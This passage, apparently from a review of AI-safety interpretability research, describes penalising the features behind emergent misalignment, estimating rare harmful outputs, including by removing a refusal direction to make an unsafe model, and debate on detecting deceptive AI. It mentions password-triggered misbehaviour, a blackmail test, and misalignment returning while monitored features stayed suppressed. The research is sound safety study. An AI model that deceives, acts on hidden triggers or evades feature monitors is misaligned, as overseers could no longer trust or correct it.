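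They looked for the features responsible in three steps:

1. They ran both models on 44 questions and picked out the features whose average activity differed most.
2. They added each feature's pattern to the original model's activations to see whether it began to misbehave, and pushed the misaligned model's activations the opposite way to see whether it stopped.
3. They measured how strongly each surviving feature could change the behaviour before too much of the output became incoherent, and kept the best 20.

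The intervention in the second step distinguishes features that cause the behaviour from those that only occur alongside it, as swapping the laterality markers did for the X-ray networks.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of squared shifts in the 20 features

The penalty counts only shifts in the harmful direction, measured against the original model on the same text. With λ at 1,000, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21% and hardly any output was incoherent. With λ at 100,000, they fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one containing the features worked better, reducing misaligned answers from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence.

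The features also worked for other training data. Across six other subjects, including health advice and insecure program code, penalising the same 20 features reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. (Since the task was to give bad advice, the model had to keep giving it in one subject without spreading it to others.)

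Knowing which features caused the behaviour mattered, because penalising random features, or those that had changed most, gave little or only part of the benefit. The method also did better than four alternatives, including a general penalty for departing from the original model's outputs and a steering method from the 2025 work on persona vectors. But the experiment didn't compare it with mixing well-behaved examples into the training data, which a developer would probably try first. So it doesn't show that the developer would have needed to know the features.

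The repair did not last when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning for more passes through the data. Misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers were not necessary for this. The first 20 features were a cause of the misalignment, but a second search found others at the same layer that could also produce it. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

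### Estimating failures too rare to see

Access to a model's internals might also help a developer estimate how often a failure occurs when testing is unlikely to reveal it. By the rule of three, showing that a harmful answer occurs less than once in a billion attempts takes about three billion attempts without one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) investigated whether such probabilities can be estimated with less computation.

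The experiment used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words. For each kind, it tested 256 words or pieces of words that a model would output next between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. About 4.3 billion runs established the true probabilities. Each estimation method then had the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once.

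One of their methods estimates how often a model produces a rare output by splitting the model's final activations into two parts and recombining them as if they were independent. Suppose the output requires both parts to be unusually high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. In 65,536 runs, each part will be high about 66 times, but probably never both at once. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which 66 × 66, or about one in a million, produce the output. But if a high first part makes a high second part ten times as likely, the true rate is one in 100,000, and the estimate is ten times too low.

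This method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the output and then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Wu and Hilton remain interested in internals because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen result, but anyone who knows how the function behaves can say how likely each result is. Testers would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only when given a secret password.

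Later work on the same benchmark makes the ranking less clear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the original comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, searching for inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. The paper's method works on activations and breaks a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might be broken into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous one.

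When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method was best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted far more, the recombination method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer auditing for a catastrophe might prefer that bias, but it might not suit one who has to investigate every alarm.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. At some computing budgets, the squared error was more than 100 times smaller than with sampling, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. The networks were simple and untrained, with random weights. Training creates the structure that makes a network useful, but it may also make the method's approximations less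 accurate.

For full-sized language models, a cruder use of internals already helps. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its likeliest next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. To estimate such probabilities more cheaply, they located a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests and used it to make an unsafe version of the model. They sampled from the unsafe version and gave each reply a weight:

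weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful replies in 500 attempts, and each was 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the original model. The estimate for the original model is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It relies on a second model to judge which replies are harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that this judge might miss harm produced by a capable misaligned system.

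It also estimates the risk for one exact wording at a time. Harmless-looking rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead, using an automatic search that needs no examples of the failure. In the cases that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with the search included. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody has to interpret the adjusted weights, so the gain comes from access to the model's internals rather than from understanding them.

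### How far reading a model can go

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models, and aimed for methods that could reliably detect most problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful that year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thought interpretability was useful as one safeguard among several, but did not expect it to show with high confidence that an advanced model is not deceptive, partly because researchers cannot tell what their methods have missed.

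These positions are closer than their titles suggest, because detecting most problems falls far short of certifying that none remain. If a model has 20 independent problems and a method finds each with 90% probability, the method has only a 12% chance of finding them all. Amodei's target would still be very valuable, since a developer could repair 18 of the 20 on average.

Work from 2026 supports Nanda's caution about certification. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found features that controlled a behaviour at one layer of a fairly small model, but further training produced the behaviour through other features. Wu and colleagues can calculate outputs from weights alone, but have shown this only for untrained networks. Neither result rules out better methods, and larger laboratories may have some. But nobody could use either method to show that a deployed language model has no dangerous behaviour left.

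Partial understanding can still be useful when something else checks the result. If Xing and colleagues had misdiagnosed a failure, the retrained model would have failed the problem again. In the method of Angell and colleagues, a poorly chosen direction mostly wastes samples, because the method weights the samples to correct for the difference between the two models. But if the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harmful reply, the estimate will probably leave that kind out. A developer can reduce this risk by comparing the estimate with plain sampling wherever the failure is common enough for plain sampling to detect.

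Certification has no such check, because the developer would be relying on the reading in cases that tests cannot cover. Training against a reading makes it even less trustworthy, much as Anthropic made its blackmail test less useful by training on similar material. In the longer runs of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the penalty was still suppressing the 20 features when the misbehaviour returned. Someone who monitored only those features could have concluded that the model was safe.
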